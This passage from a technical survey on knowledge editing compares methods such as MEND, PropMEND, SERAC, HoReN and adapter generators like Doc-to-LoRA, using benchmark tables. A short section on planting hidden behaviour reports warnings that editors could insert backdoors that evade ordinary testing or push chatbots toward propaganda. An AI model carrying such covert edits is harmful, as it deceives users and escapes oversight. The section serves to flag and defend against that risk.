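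CounterFact favours ROME to some degree because ROME ties each edit to the key at the last token of the subject's name, so a different name receives less of the change. But another group, Yang and colleagues, later found the same contrast in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. With single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, MEND's locality was 0.99 on zsRE and 0.58 on CounterFact, while ROME scored above 0.97 on both.

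### Facts that follow from an edit

A model that has learned that Boris Johnson is prime minister should also be able to say whether he is a private citizen. Mitchell and colleagues note that rephrasings of the edited question can't test this. ROME and MALMEN also fail to carry an edit over to the reversed statement. ROME needs separate edits for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", and MALMEN has the same problem with Paris and France.

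Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, kept MEND's editor network but trained it on consequences instead of rephrasings. One training step works as follows:

1. The model processes a new fact $f$ as plain text, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK". The inner loss, $-\log p_W(f)$, covers every token of the sentence. MEND's inner loss covers only the answer to a question.
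2. The editor turns the resulting gradient into a weight change, which gives the edited weights $\tilde W$.
3. The edited model receives $P$ questions $q_i$ that depend on the fact, with answers $a_i$. One asks in what year the prime minister of the UK was born (1962), and another asks for the prime minister's party. The outer loss is

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

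4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss into the editor, together with the usual KL penalty for unrelated inputs.

When someone later uses the editor, it receives only the sentence. The model must already know when Starmer was born, and the edit has to let it use that knowledge when asked about the "prime minister of the UK". PropMEND also edits more layers than MEND, including lower ones. In a 28-layer Qwen model, it edits the top 14, while MEND edits the top three by default.

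Liu and colleagues first tested the method on RippleEdit, a dataset of edits with questions about their consequences. A model can answer some of these questions by copying, because the answer appears word for word in the new fact. The table reports those questions separately. Scores are in per cent and are for answers that Llama-3.2-1B generated and another language model judged. The last column covers facts that the edit should not change, and it also excludes questions whose answers appear in the edit.

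| Method | Answer appears in the fact | Answer does not appear | Facts that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the sentence | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

MEND looks effective when the answer can be copied from the edited fact, but when the answer must be inferred, it scores slightly worse than the unedited model. PropMEND more than doubles the unedited model's score on these inference questions, but it also gains almost 8 points on facts that the edit should leave unchanged. The model may therefore also be learning something about the dataset's usual answers from the edits, which may explain part of the 13-point gain on inference questions.

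Liu and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of RippleEdit, which is that many of its questions concern obscure facts. A model that has never learned who Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, however good the edit is. Liu and colleagues therefore built Controlled RippleEdit, in which every question combines an invented person or company with well-known facts. One entry states that Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. The model then has to name the currency of the country where he was born.

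The training set has 4,000 such entries. Separate test sets use real entities (such as countries) that never appear in training, relations (such as "currency of") that never appear, or both. These are the results in per cent for Qwen-2.5-1.5B:

| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
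| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |

On familiar material, PropMEND performs as well as a model given the fact in its prompt. Most of this performance comes from the outer loss. When Liu and colleagues went back to rephrasings instead of consequence questions in that loss, the score of a version that edits only five layers fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. Moving the edit to the top five layers lowered the score less, to 41.2%.

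But the score falls by almost half when either the entities or the relations are new, and to 17.7% when both are. The larger editor, with 3.4 billion parameters and 30,000 training entries, nearly solves the familiar cases but gains only 0.1 points on the hardest ones. A likely explanation is that the editor learned which attributes to attach to a new name when the text mentions the United States, instead of a general way to connect a new fact with old ones. A model's score drops far less on new material when the fact is in its prompt.

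PropMEND's results are all for single edits. The larger editor has more than twice as many parameters as the model it edits. In preliminary tests, edited models tended to write worse when the question called for a long answer.

There is little evidence on whether models can answer questions about the consequences of edited facts after long sequences of edits. Li and colleagues did not test this with RLEdit. Ma and colleagues did with StableEdit, their refinement of UltraEdit, on the WikiBigEdit dataset. After 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, the model answered 78.9% of the edited questions correctly but only 37.2% of those that combined several facts. A version without normalisation answered 29.9% of the combined questions correctly, even though its edits had almost no effect.

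### How the answers are scored

MEND's zsRE scores fell sharply in the single-edit tests when the model had to write its own answers. Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions they assembled from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They edited each model on one question at a time, using only questions it had answered wrongly. The next table gives reliability on Llama-2-7b-chat in per cent.

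| Editor | Usual scoring | Model writes its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as a fall from about 96% to 38.5%. GRACE and WISE, which keep edits in added components, considerably lower the 38.5% average. The other four editors average 52%, which is still far below the usual scores.

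The two scoring methods differ in four ways, and Yang and colleagues varied each separately on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions. (MEND was not compatible with this model.) Their results can be arranged as a series of steps, each keeping the earlier changes.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
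| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| A judge decides whether the answer is right | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Even an instruction as simple as "Please answer the question" lowers each editor's score by around 6 points, because the edit has to work in a slightly different context. In the next step, the model no longer receives the correct tokens, so one mistake can lead to another. The judge then gives no partial credit to answers that match only some of the target's tokens, such as MALMEN's near misses.

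Letting the model generate until it stops on its own lowers the score the most, by 17 to 23 points, because the output then includes whatever the model adds after its answer. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. Another gave the target answer "Mary Kom" to a question about India's upper house of parliament and then described her as a boxer.

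The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, even if the name is right. Part of the fall therefore reflects a failure to stop rather than a failure to store the fact. The failure to stop may be easier to fix. At the last step, FT-M scored only 20.2% without the instruction before the question, and adding those few words raised the score by more than 30 points. Yang and colleagues name reliable stopping as a goal for future editors.

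Even if a judge ignored everything after the answer, 22% to 30% of these single edits would still fail. UltraEdit's similar drop after 20,000 edits suggests newer editors have the same problem.

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another on each of three models. When the models answered freely, FT-M kept an average reliability of 40.5%, while the other five editors averaged about 3%. MEND scored zero under every scoring method they used. FT-M's locality was low, ranging from 0.4% to 20.4% across the three models.

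### General ability after many edits

Asking an edited model about unrelated facts can miss wider damage, so researchers also run it on standard tests and compare its scores with the original model's. Many of these tests come from GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether one sentence follows from another.

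Early results were poor. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the scores of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-1-7B fluctuated and drifted downward as single edits with ROME or another editor, KN, accumulated. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), LLaMA-2-7B stayed fairly stable for about 50 zsRE edits with ROME or MEMIT, but MEND markedly damaged it within 20. The same study introduced PRUNE, an add-on that limits how much edits disturb the model. When PRUNE was added to MEMIT, the model stayed close to its original scores after 100 edits.

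It is unclear whether larger models withstand editing better. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* reports more damage in larger models after the same number of edits, while *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found smaller models more vulnerable. The 2024 paper also found that, with most editing methods, performance declined more slowly in models trained to follow instructions.

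Newer editors designed for long sequences preserve the model's general abilities much better. Li and colleagues made 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, then measured F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, on five GLUE tasks and the MMLU exam. With RLEdit, the model performed about as well as before editing. With the older methods its scores fell, and with some they collapsed completely. Ma and colleagues extended the GLUE tests to 30,000 edits. Scores stayed largely stable with StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit but fell quickly with editors that lack running normalisation.

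These tests suggest that normalised updates prevent a general collapse, but they mostly require only choosing a label or an option. A model could pass them and still have become worse at writing or multi-step reasoning. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) tests edited models on film reviews, logical inference and the more demanding maths problems of GSM8K. After thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, models did substantially worse on all three, while the study's own editor preserved nearly all of the original ability after 10,000 edits. The comparison did not include RLEdit or UltraEdit.

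## Storing edits outside the weights

An editor that leaves a model's weights unchanged can't degrade the abilities those weights hold. It stores each correction separately and, for every new question, checks whether one of them applies. MEND's developers turned to this approach in 2022, months after MEND, having already tried a simple version of it in the MEND paper.

### A cache of edited answers

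The cache that Mitchell and colleagues describe in an appendix needs no training. For each edit, it stores the label and the average of the model's final-layer vectors over the question's tokens. If the average vector of a new question lies within a set distance of a stored one, the cache returns the stored label. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

Mitchell and colleagues chose the distance for each test so that the cache did about as much damage as MEND, then also tested half and double that distance. Each cell gives edit success, then drawdown.

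| Test | MEND | Cache | Half the distance | Twice the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, BERT | >0.99 / <0.001 | 0.96 / <0.001 | 0.70 / <0.001 | >0.99 / 0.250 |
| zsRE, BART | 0.98 / 0.002 | >0.99 / 0.002 | 0.70 / <0.001 | 1.00 / 0.220 |
| Harder zsRE, BART | 0.66 / <0.001 | 0.32 / 0.002 | – | – |
| Wikitext, distilGPT-2 | 0.86 / 0.225 | 0.001 / 0.211 | <0.001 / 0.037 | 0.002 / 2.770 |

The cache does about as well as MEND on short questions and claims, which suggests that these tests require little more than recognising a reworded sentence. It fails completely on Wikitext, where the passages are around ten times as long and full of distracting detail.

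The cache is also sensitive to the chosen distance, which was 6.5 for FEVER, 3 for zsRE and 2.5 for Wikitext. It misses many rephrasings at half the distance and returns edited answers to unrelated questions at twice the distance. If BART started at the 22% accuracy that De Cao and colleagues measured, the drawdown of 0.220 on zsRE would be a loss of all its accuracy.

### SERAC

SERAC replaces the fixed distance with a trained network and adds a second network to write the answers. Mitchell and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

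1. An edit is a piece of text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". SERAC adds it to a list.
2. When a new question $x$ arrives, a scope classifier $g$ estimates, for each stored edit $z_i$, the probability that the edit should affect the answer.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a "counterfactual model" $h$ receives that edit together with the question and writes the answer. Otherwise the original model answers.

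With $i^*$ as the edit with the highest probability, the output is

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } g(z_{i^*}, x) \geq 0.5 \\ f_{base}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two networks train separately. The classifier learns from pairs of edits and questions, labelled 1 if the edit applies and 0 if it doesn't. The counterfactual model learns to produce the right answer from the edit and the question. For T5-large, the classifier was distilBERT and the counterfactual model was T5-small, both much smaller models.

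Neither of SERAC's networks needs the original model's weights or gradients, so one trained editor can work with several models. Mitchell and colleagues used the same editor with T5 models of different sizes, and edit success on zsRE stayed above 0.99. The order of the edits makes no difference because each is a separate entry in the list.

SERAC clearly outperformed MEND on ordinary zsRE questions, and by a wider margin on three harder tests. The first is a harder zsRE set, which includes true-or-false questions that follow from an edit, as well as questions that resemble the edited ones but whose answers should not change. For example, an edit about the class of the USS Lawrence should not affect the answer about the class of the USS Sumner. In the second test, on fact-checking, each edit is a sentence of new evidence, such as a count of coronavirus cases in Idaho. In the third, an edit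 like "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative" should change only a chatbot's opinion of bananas.

Each cell shows edit success, then drawdown. Drawdown is the share of changed answers in the first two rows and a KL divergence in the third. The editors applied ten edits at once in the tests for the first two rows and five in the test for the third.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Cache | MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
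| Harder zsRE, T5-large | 0.321 / 0.109 | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.913 / 0.028 |
| Fact-checking, BERT | 0.601 / 0.002 | 0.565 / 0.010 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.877 / 0.051 |
| Opinions, BlenderBot | – | – | 0.494 / 2.149 | 0.991 / 0 |

On the last two tests, every editor except SERAC performs at about chance level. The cache slightly outperforms MEND on the harder zsRE questions, the reverse of the 2021 result, but this time MEND made ten edits at once.

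SERAC's remaining errors come mostly from the classifier. Of the harder zsRE questions that an edit should affect, the classifier recognised only 85.5%, while the counterfactual model answered 98.7% correctly. The classifier was right on 70.6% of fact-checking claims that looked relevant to an edit but weren't. A classifier that compresses each sentence into one vector may not reliably distinguish a claim of 105,000 deaths from one of 111,000. One that reads the edit and the question together works better but takes longer.

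*Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023), a survey, criticises SERAC for relying too heavily on editing datasets to train its two networks. MEND and RLEdit have the same weakness. A limitation more specific to SERAC is that it retrieves only one edit per question, so it cannot combine two corrections in an answer.

### Are gradients a poor signal for editing?

Mitchell and colleagues suspected that MEND's reliance on gradients caused its failures with many edits and with related facts. The gradient for "Who is the UK PM?" shows which weights matter for that question. But because different parts of a network can specialise in different inputs, it may reveal little about the weights behind "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which the edit should also affect. SERAC instead compares the text of the edit with the text of the new question.

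Their experiments don't isolate this cause. The cache uses no gradients either, and it did about as badly as MEND on the harder zsRE set. Mitchell and colleagues also tried keeping SERAC's list and classifier but letting T5-large answer with the retrieved edit in its prompt. Edit success on the harder set was only 0.278, so much of SERAC's advantage comes from a second model trained specifically to apply edits. (Newer language models make better use of their prompts and might not need one.)

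The part of the argument about the number of edits applies much less to later editors. UltraEdit starts from the same keys and output gradients as MEND but retains most of 20,000 edits. MEND's trouble with many edits therefore seems to come from how it scales and combines the gradients.

The part about related facts is better supported. PropMEND showed that a gradient-based editor can learn to update the consequences of a fact, but mostly the kinds in its training data. Gu and colleagues, who developed UltraEdit, also acknowledge that gradients may concentrate on punctuation or the last token instead of the subject. If the model relies on an accidental cue, such as a particular adjective, the gradients can point to that cue instead of the fact.

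### HoReN: a codebook inside one layer

Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, store edits in a codebook attached to a single layer of an otherwise frozen model. Their design, from May 2026, builds on GRACE, which looks up edits by distance much as the cache does. HoReN handles an edit and a later question as follows:

1. The frozen model processes the edit question. HoReN averages the vectors that enter the chosen layer over the last part of the prompt (60% of the tokens for most models) and scales the result to length 1. This is the edit's key, $k_i$.
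2. HoReN trains a value vector $v_i$ for up to 50 gradient steps, until adding it to the layer's output at the last prompt token makes the model give the new answer. It stores the key, the value and the answer.
3. For a later question, HoReN computes a vector $q$ in the same way and moves it slightly towards the stored keys it resembles.
4. If the cosine similarity between $q$ and the closest key exceeds a threshold (0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B), HoReN adds that key's value to the layer's output. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

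The third step comes from Hopfield networks, a kind of memory in which a noisy input settles into the nearest stored pattern:

$$q \leftarrow \mathrm{norm}\Big(0.9\,q + 0.1\,\mathrm{norm}\big(\textstyle\sum_i p_i k_i\big)\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{20\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{20\,q\cdot k_j}}$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ scales a vector to length 1. Suppose a rephrasing has a similarity of 0.82 to the right key, just under the threshold, and that this key dominates the sum. One step raises the similarity to 0.852, and the edit applies. Repeating the step eventually pulls unrelated questions towards stored edits too. Locality falls to about 0.6 with four steps and to about 0.07 with eight or more.

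After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, a GRACE-style codebook had a generality of 0.07. Scaling the vectors to length 1 raised this to 0.33, and adding the Hopfield step raised it to 0.93. The comparison kept the threshold fixed, so it doesn't show how much a lower threshold would have raised generality without the Hopfield step.

Fang and colleagues compared HoReN with earlier editors on long sequences of zsRE edits to the same model. These are the scores after 10,000 edits:

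| Editor | Where it stores edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | weights | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | weights | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| GRACE | codebook | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| WISE | copy of one matrix | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| HoReN | codebook | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that every earlier editor fails in some way before 10,000 edits, while HoReN still scores at least 0.89 on all three measures after 50,000. Storing edits outside the weights is not enough by itself, since GRACE fails on nearly all rephrasings and WISE loses most of its edits.

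HoReN does less well when unrelated questions resemble the edits. On WikiBigEdit, where these questions share subjects with the edited facts, its locality was 0.65 after 1,000 edits, compared with 0.19 for AlphaEdit. Its generality was only 0.66 after 10,000 zsRE edits on GPT-OSS-20B, where Fang and colleagues had to attach the codebook to an attention layer.

### Two verdicts on UltraEdit

Fang and colleagues found low locality for UltraEdit, which seems to contradict Gu and colleagues' finding that it was stable over far longer sequences of edits. The two studies mostly agree on UltraEdit's reliability, which was 86% in one and 90.1% in the other, on closely related models.

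The papers disagree about locality, which they measure differently. Gu and colleagues measure accuracy on unrelated questions, while Fang and colleagues check whether the edited model's answers match those of the unedited model, as Wan and colleagues did for MALMEN.

In Gu and colleagues' test, accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points, but a locality of 0.42 means that 58% of the answer tokens changed. Most of these changes probably either replaced one wrong answer with another or were losses offset by gains elsewhere. UltraEdit seems to preserve accuracy, but it changes the model's other answers.

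The size of the problem also depends on the model. After 1,000 edits, UltraEdit's locality was 0.54 on Llama-3.1-8B but 0.89 on Qwen2.5-7B. Fang and colleagues ran it for 10,000 edits only on the Llama model, saying it would take too long on the others, which is surprising because UltraEdit is one of the fastest editors available. The editing schedules may also differ, since Gu and colleagues apply 100 facts per update and Fang and colleagues define their test one edit at a time.

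HoReN's own scores may be somewhat too high. Fang and colleagues let the model generate its answer but stop it at the length of the correct one, so they would miss anything false it might have added after that point.

### What each approach costs

The times below were measured in different studies on different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. The last row is inferred from the designs, not measured.

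| | MEND | UltraEdit | SERAC | HoReN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training before the first edit | up to a day, for each model | none | two small networks, reusable across models | none, but two settings to choose for each model |
| Time per edit | about 0.01 s in a large batch | about 0.07 s | adds one list entry | about 1.7 s |
| Storage as edits accumulate | no growth | no growth | about 3 kB per edit | about 8,000 numbers per edit |
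| Time per answer | unchanged | unchanged | 92 ms instead of 87 ms, or 31 ms if an edit applies | 100 ms, against 30 ms with AlphaEdit |
| Undoing an edit | subtract its weight change, if someone kept it | hard, because one update covers many facts | delete the entry | delete the entry |
| Inspecting edits | not readable from the weights | not readable from the weights | readable text | stored answers are readable |

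When an edit applies, SERAC answers faster because it uses T5-small instead of T5-large. The smaller model may lack abilities required to answer the question, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some uses may require bigger networks. In their fact-checking test, where the classifier read every edit together with the claim, answering took 19 milliseconds instead of 7.

Storage matters only when the list of edits is very long. Two million edits would take about 6 gigabytes in SERAC. In HoReN, they would require around 16 billion numbers, twice the number of weights in the 8-billion-parameter model they correct. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the list, but this would bring back the risks of changing weights.

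### Planting hidden behaviour

In the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues warn that the maintainers of a deployed model could use an editor to build in backdoors or other hidden behaviour. High locality makes such edits harder to detect, because tests on ordinary questions will rarely include the few inputs they affect. The changed weights also contain no record of who made the edit or why.

A readable list of edits makes inspection easier, but only for people who have access to it. Mitchell and colleagues used SERAC to turn a chatbot's mostly negative remarks about vaccines into positive ones. They warn that an oppressive government could demand edits that make chatbots produce propaganda. Gu and colleagues add that UltraEdit's low hardware requirements let more people tamper with models on a large scale. They recommend cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, which let users check that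 nobody has altered a model since its release but can't reveal what the publisher changed before then.

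## Generating a low-rank adapter from text instead of a gradient

In 2026 several groups built systems that edit a model without using the gradient. A network processes a document once and outputs a LoRA adapter, a low-rank weight change stored as two thin matrices. With the adapter attached, a frozen language model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. KnowledgeEditor took a correction as text in 2021, but still needed the gradient to produce a weight change. Generative Adapter, which Chen, Fang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, was an early system that generated an adapter directly from text.

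### Doc-to-LoRA

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) starts from context distillation. In this technique, the model first answers questions with a document in its prompt. A copy then trains on the same questions without the document until its answers match. This works, but every new document needs its own training run.

Doc-to-LoRA trains a network $H_\phi$ to output the resulting weight change in one step. For a document $c$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$ that the model wrote with the document in its prompt, training minimises

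$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over many documents and questions. Only $\phi$ changes, while the model's weights $\theta$ stay frozen. Making an adapter takes four steps:

1. The frozen model reads the document, and Doc-to-LoRA keeps the vectors that enter each layer, one per token.
2. For each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to these token vectors, and each collects a weighted mixture of them. The result has the same size for a short document as for a long one.
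3. Output heads turn each of the eight mixtures into a row vector $a_i^\top$ and a column vector $b_i$. The layer's last MLP matrix becomes $W + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8} b_i a_i^\top$, where $\alpha$ is a learned scale.
4. If the document is longer than about 8,000 tokens, Doc-to-LoRA splits it into chunks and produces eight pairs for each. The adapter contains all of them, so its rank grows with the number of chunks.

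The main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. Charakorn and colleagues took most of their training documents from educational web pages and had a larger model write ten questions about each. They report about 3.2 million documents in their paper but 20 million in their ICML 2026 slides. Training took around five days on eight H200 GPUs, and every new base model requires another run.

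### Compared with MEND

| | MEND | Doc-to-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Input | key and output gradient of each token in a correction | vectors of each token in a document, from every layer |
| Computation in the large model | forward and backward pass | forward pass |
| Output for one matrix | one rank-1 change per token | eight rank-1 changes per chunk |
| Matrices changed | two per block, in the last few blocks | one per block, in every block |
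| Trained to | give the new answer to a rephrasing | give the answer the model would give with the document in its prompt |
| Protection for unrelated inputs | KL penalty | none |
| Trained parameters | 315 million for GPT-J | 309 million for Gemma-2-2B |

Both networks output sums of rank-1 matrices. Each $a_i$ corresponds to MEND's new key, and each $b_i$ to its new output gradient. Either change can be removed, but MEND's only if someone kept a copy.

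The inputs differ more, because an output gradient depends on the model's current answer. The gradient is close to zero if the model already assigns high probability to the desired answer, and larger if it assigns more probability to another. When Doc-to-LoRA makes an adapter, it has no desired answer and computes no loss, so any sign that a document contradicts what the model has learned must come from the vectors the model produces as it processes the document.

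The adapter is also large for a single fact. For Gemma-2-2B, it has eight pairs in each of 26 layers, or about 2.4 million numbers, whether the text is one sentence or 8,000 tokens long.

### How well the adapters answer questions

Charakorn and colleagues compare each method with the same model given the document in its prompt. The table shows each method's score as a share of that model's score. They run context distillation separately on each document, using 20 generated questions for the first three tests and 25 for the others.

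| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Context distillation |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short passages | 81% | 69% |
| DROP, reasoning over passages | 66% | 50% |
| ROPES, applying background knowledge | 91% | 78% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, long documents | 86% | 75% |
| MultiFieldQA, long documents | 48% | 53% |
| QASPER, scientific papers | 53% | 48% |

Doc-to-LoRA makes an adapter in under a second, while distillation takes minutes. Distillation improves with more questions, but on a sample of SQuAD it reached 65% with 100 questions and took more than ten minutes per passage. Doc-to-LoRA reached 87% on the same sample.

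The long documents run to 32,000 tokens, while the longest training example has 2,344, which may explain the weak results on two of the three tests. On Mistral-7B, neither method did much better on long documents than the model did without any document. Doubling the adapter's rank to 16 improved results on short passages, raising the SQuAD result from 81% to 90%.

The training target matters too. Halfway through training, a version that learned to match the model's full output probabilities reached 82% on SQuAD, compared with 76% for one that learned only to predict the next token.

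### SHINE

Doc-to-LoRA computes each layer's adapter from the vectors entering that layer, so an early layer's adapter can't use what later layers compute from the document. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. It appends 148 learned "memory" tokens to the document and processes the whole text with the language model, which has its own trained adapter for this step. A small transformer then passes information in both directions between the memory tokens and between the layers.

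SHINE cuts up the vectors of its memory tokens and reshapes them into the two thin matrices, without using output heads. It has just enough memory tokens for these vectors to contain as many numbers as the adapter needs. For the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B, this gives a rank-8 adapter for every linear layer, about 22 million numbers in total.

SHINE's training also differs. Its network first learns to generate adapters that let the model reproduce a text, or complete one whose ending the network never received. The network then trains on questions with reference answers instead of answers the model generated.

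On SQuAD, Qwen3-8B's F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) was 22.0 without the passage, 63.6 with SHINE's adapter and 86.8 with the passage in its prompt. Generative Adapter scored higher than SHINE on SQuAD, at 70.3, but SHINE led by 59.0 to 40.8 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On MS MARCO, SHINE scored 40.7, compared with 34.2 for the model with the passage in its prompt. SHINE's training included MS MARCO questions, so some of that lead may come from learning the usual form of the answers.

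*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a generator that outperforms earlier ones but still does worse than a model that reads the document directly.

### What larger networks buy

*Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, July 2026) studies how performance changes with size. The network takes a few facts, normally four, one of which is needed to answer a question, and outputs a rank-4 adapter for the upper half of a frozen Qwen2.5 model. The questions come from Wikidata and take up to four steps to answer. One example is where the head of government of Marie Curie's country was born.

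They varied one quantity $x$ at a time and fitted a power law, $L = a x^{b}$, to the final loss. A negative $b$ means that each doubling of $x$ cuts the loss by the same percentage. The last two columns give that percentage, calculated from their exponents. Rephrased questions come from three subject areas that they held out of training.

| Quantity varied | Range | Exponent $b$, ordinary test | Cut per doubling, ordinary test | Cut per doubling, rephrased questions |
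|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the network | 64 to 1,024 | −0.096 | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Number of layers in the network | 1 to 16 | −0.088 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Facts given per example | 2 to 52 | −0.080 | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Weights in the language model | 0.5 to 14 billion | −0.226 | 14.5% | 7.1% |

Returns are lowest on rephrased questions, the closest thing here to a test of generality. Increasing the width from 64 to 1,024 lowers the fitted loss from 0.68 to 0.52, but the network grows from 167 million parameters to 2.5 billion, more than the 1.5 billion in the model it generates adapters for. Increasing the depth from 1 layer to 16 has nearly the same effect on the loss and adds less than 2% to the parameters, since most of them are in the output heads.

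Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that extra compute is better used on a larger language model. That is probably right as a practical rule, but the comparison is confounded. The adapter network's output heads have to match the language model's matrices, so the adapter network also grew, from 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters. A larger language model will also already know more of these facts. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning had a similar exponent, −0.250, which suggests that much of the gain has little to do with generating adapters.

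A more basic problem is that the study describes its tests as withholding the facts, but elsewhere describes the network as generating adapters from those facts at inference time. If the tests really withheld them, a lower loss couldn't mean that the model had stored them, because none of the test facts occur in training. The study also excludes knowledge editing from its scope.

### Internalizer and a 284-billion-weight model

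In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea in October to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. They say no earlier system of this kind had been applied to a model with more than 14 billion.

Sharing most of the network between base models makes this practical. Each model has its own entry layer, which converts its vectors to a common size, and its own exit layers, which convert the results to the shapes of its matrices. The layers in between are shared, and the model-specific parts make up at most about a tenth of the parameters. The network encodes a layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth, so it can serve models with different numbers of layers. It changes only MLP matrices, because attention parts vary too much between models.

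Devine and colleagues first trained the shared part on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights, then moved it to DeepSeek, where training took another three days on 64 H200 GPUs. In a smaller experiment with 64-token documents, networks that started from the shared part passed 90% accuracy on DeepSeek, while one trained from scratch for the same number of steps stayed below 75%. Reusing the shared part saves compute compared with MEND, RLEdit and Doc-to-LoRA, which require training a new network for each model.

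The evaluation measures only how well the model reproduces a document from its adapter, using the token-by-token scoring that inflated earlier editors' results. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4% without it, so the adapter removed nearly three fifths of the errors. Devine and colleagues have not yet tested whether the model can answer questions about the documents.

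Accuracy also drops sharply on longer texts. Internalizer produces one rank-16 block for each chunk of up to 512 tokens and was trained on texts of at most eight chunks. With 16 chunks, the adapter was barely better than no adapter, and with 32, the model predicted only 22% to 25% of tokens correctly.

### Adding adapters together

Putting several blocks side by side in one adapter is the same as summing their weight changes. Interference between summed updates limited MEND, and the same problem returns when a model needs adapters for several documents.

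Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, measured how similar such adapters are across passages. They generated adapters for the same SQuAD passages with Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, and also fine-tuned adapters on each passage. The average cosine similarity between adapters for different passages was 0.888 for SHINE and 0.144 for Doc-to-LoRA. For the fine-tuned adapters it was at most 0.025, so they were almost orthogonal.

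The effect on a sum is easy to work out. If $N$ updates have length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\,c}$$

Ten orthogonal updates of length 1 have a sum of length 3.2. At the average similarity between SHINE's updates, the sum has a length of about 9.5, nearly all of it in the direction the updates share. Dividing the sum by ten returns the shared part to its length in a single update, but cuts the part specific to each document to a tenth.

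Latent Merger combines the documents one stage earlier, using the intermediate representation, or latent, that both generators compute before they produce the thin matrices. A small trained network takes the latents of $N$ documents, adds a learned correction to their mean, and passes the result through the generator's frozen final stage, which outputs one adapter of the usual rank. The network trains on groups of two to five passages to match the answers that each passage's own adapter would give.

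The table gives F1 scores on SQuAD when one merged adapter has to serve questions about 2, 5 or 10 passages.

| Method | Doc-to-LoRA, 2 / 5 / 10 passages | SHINE, 2 / 5 / 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weight changes | 30.9 / 22.9 / 0.6 | 12.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
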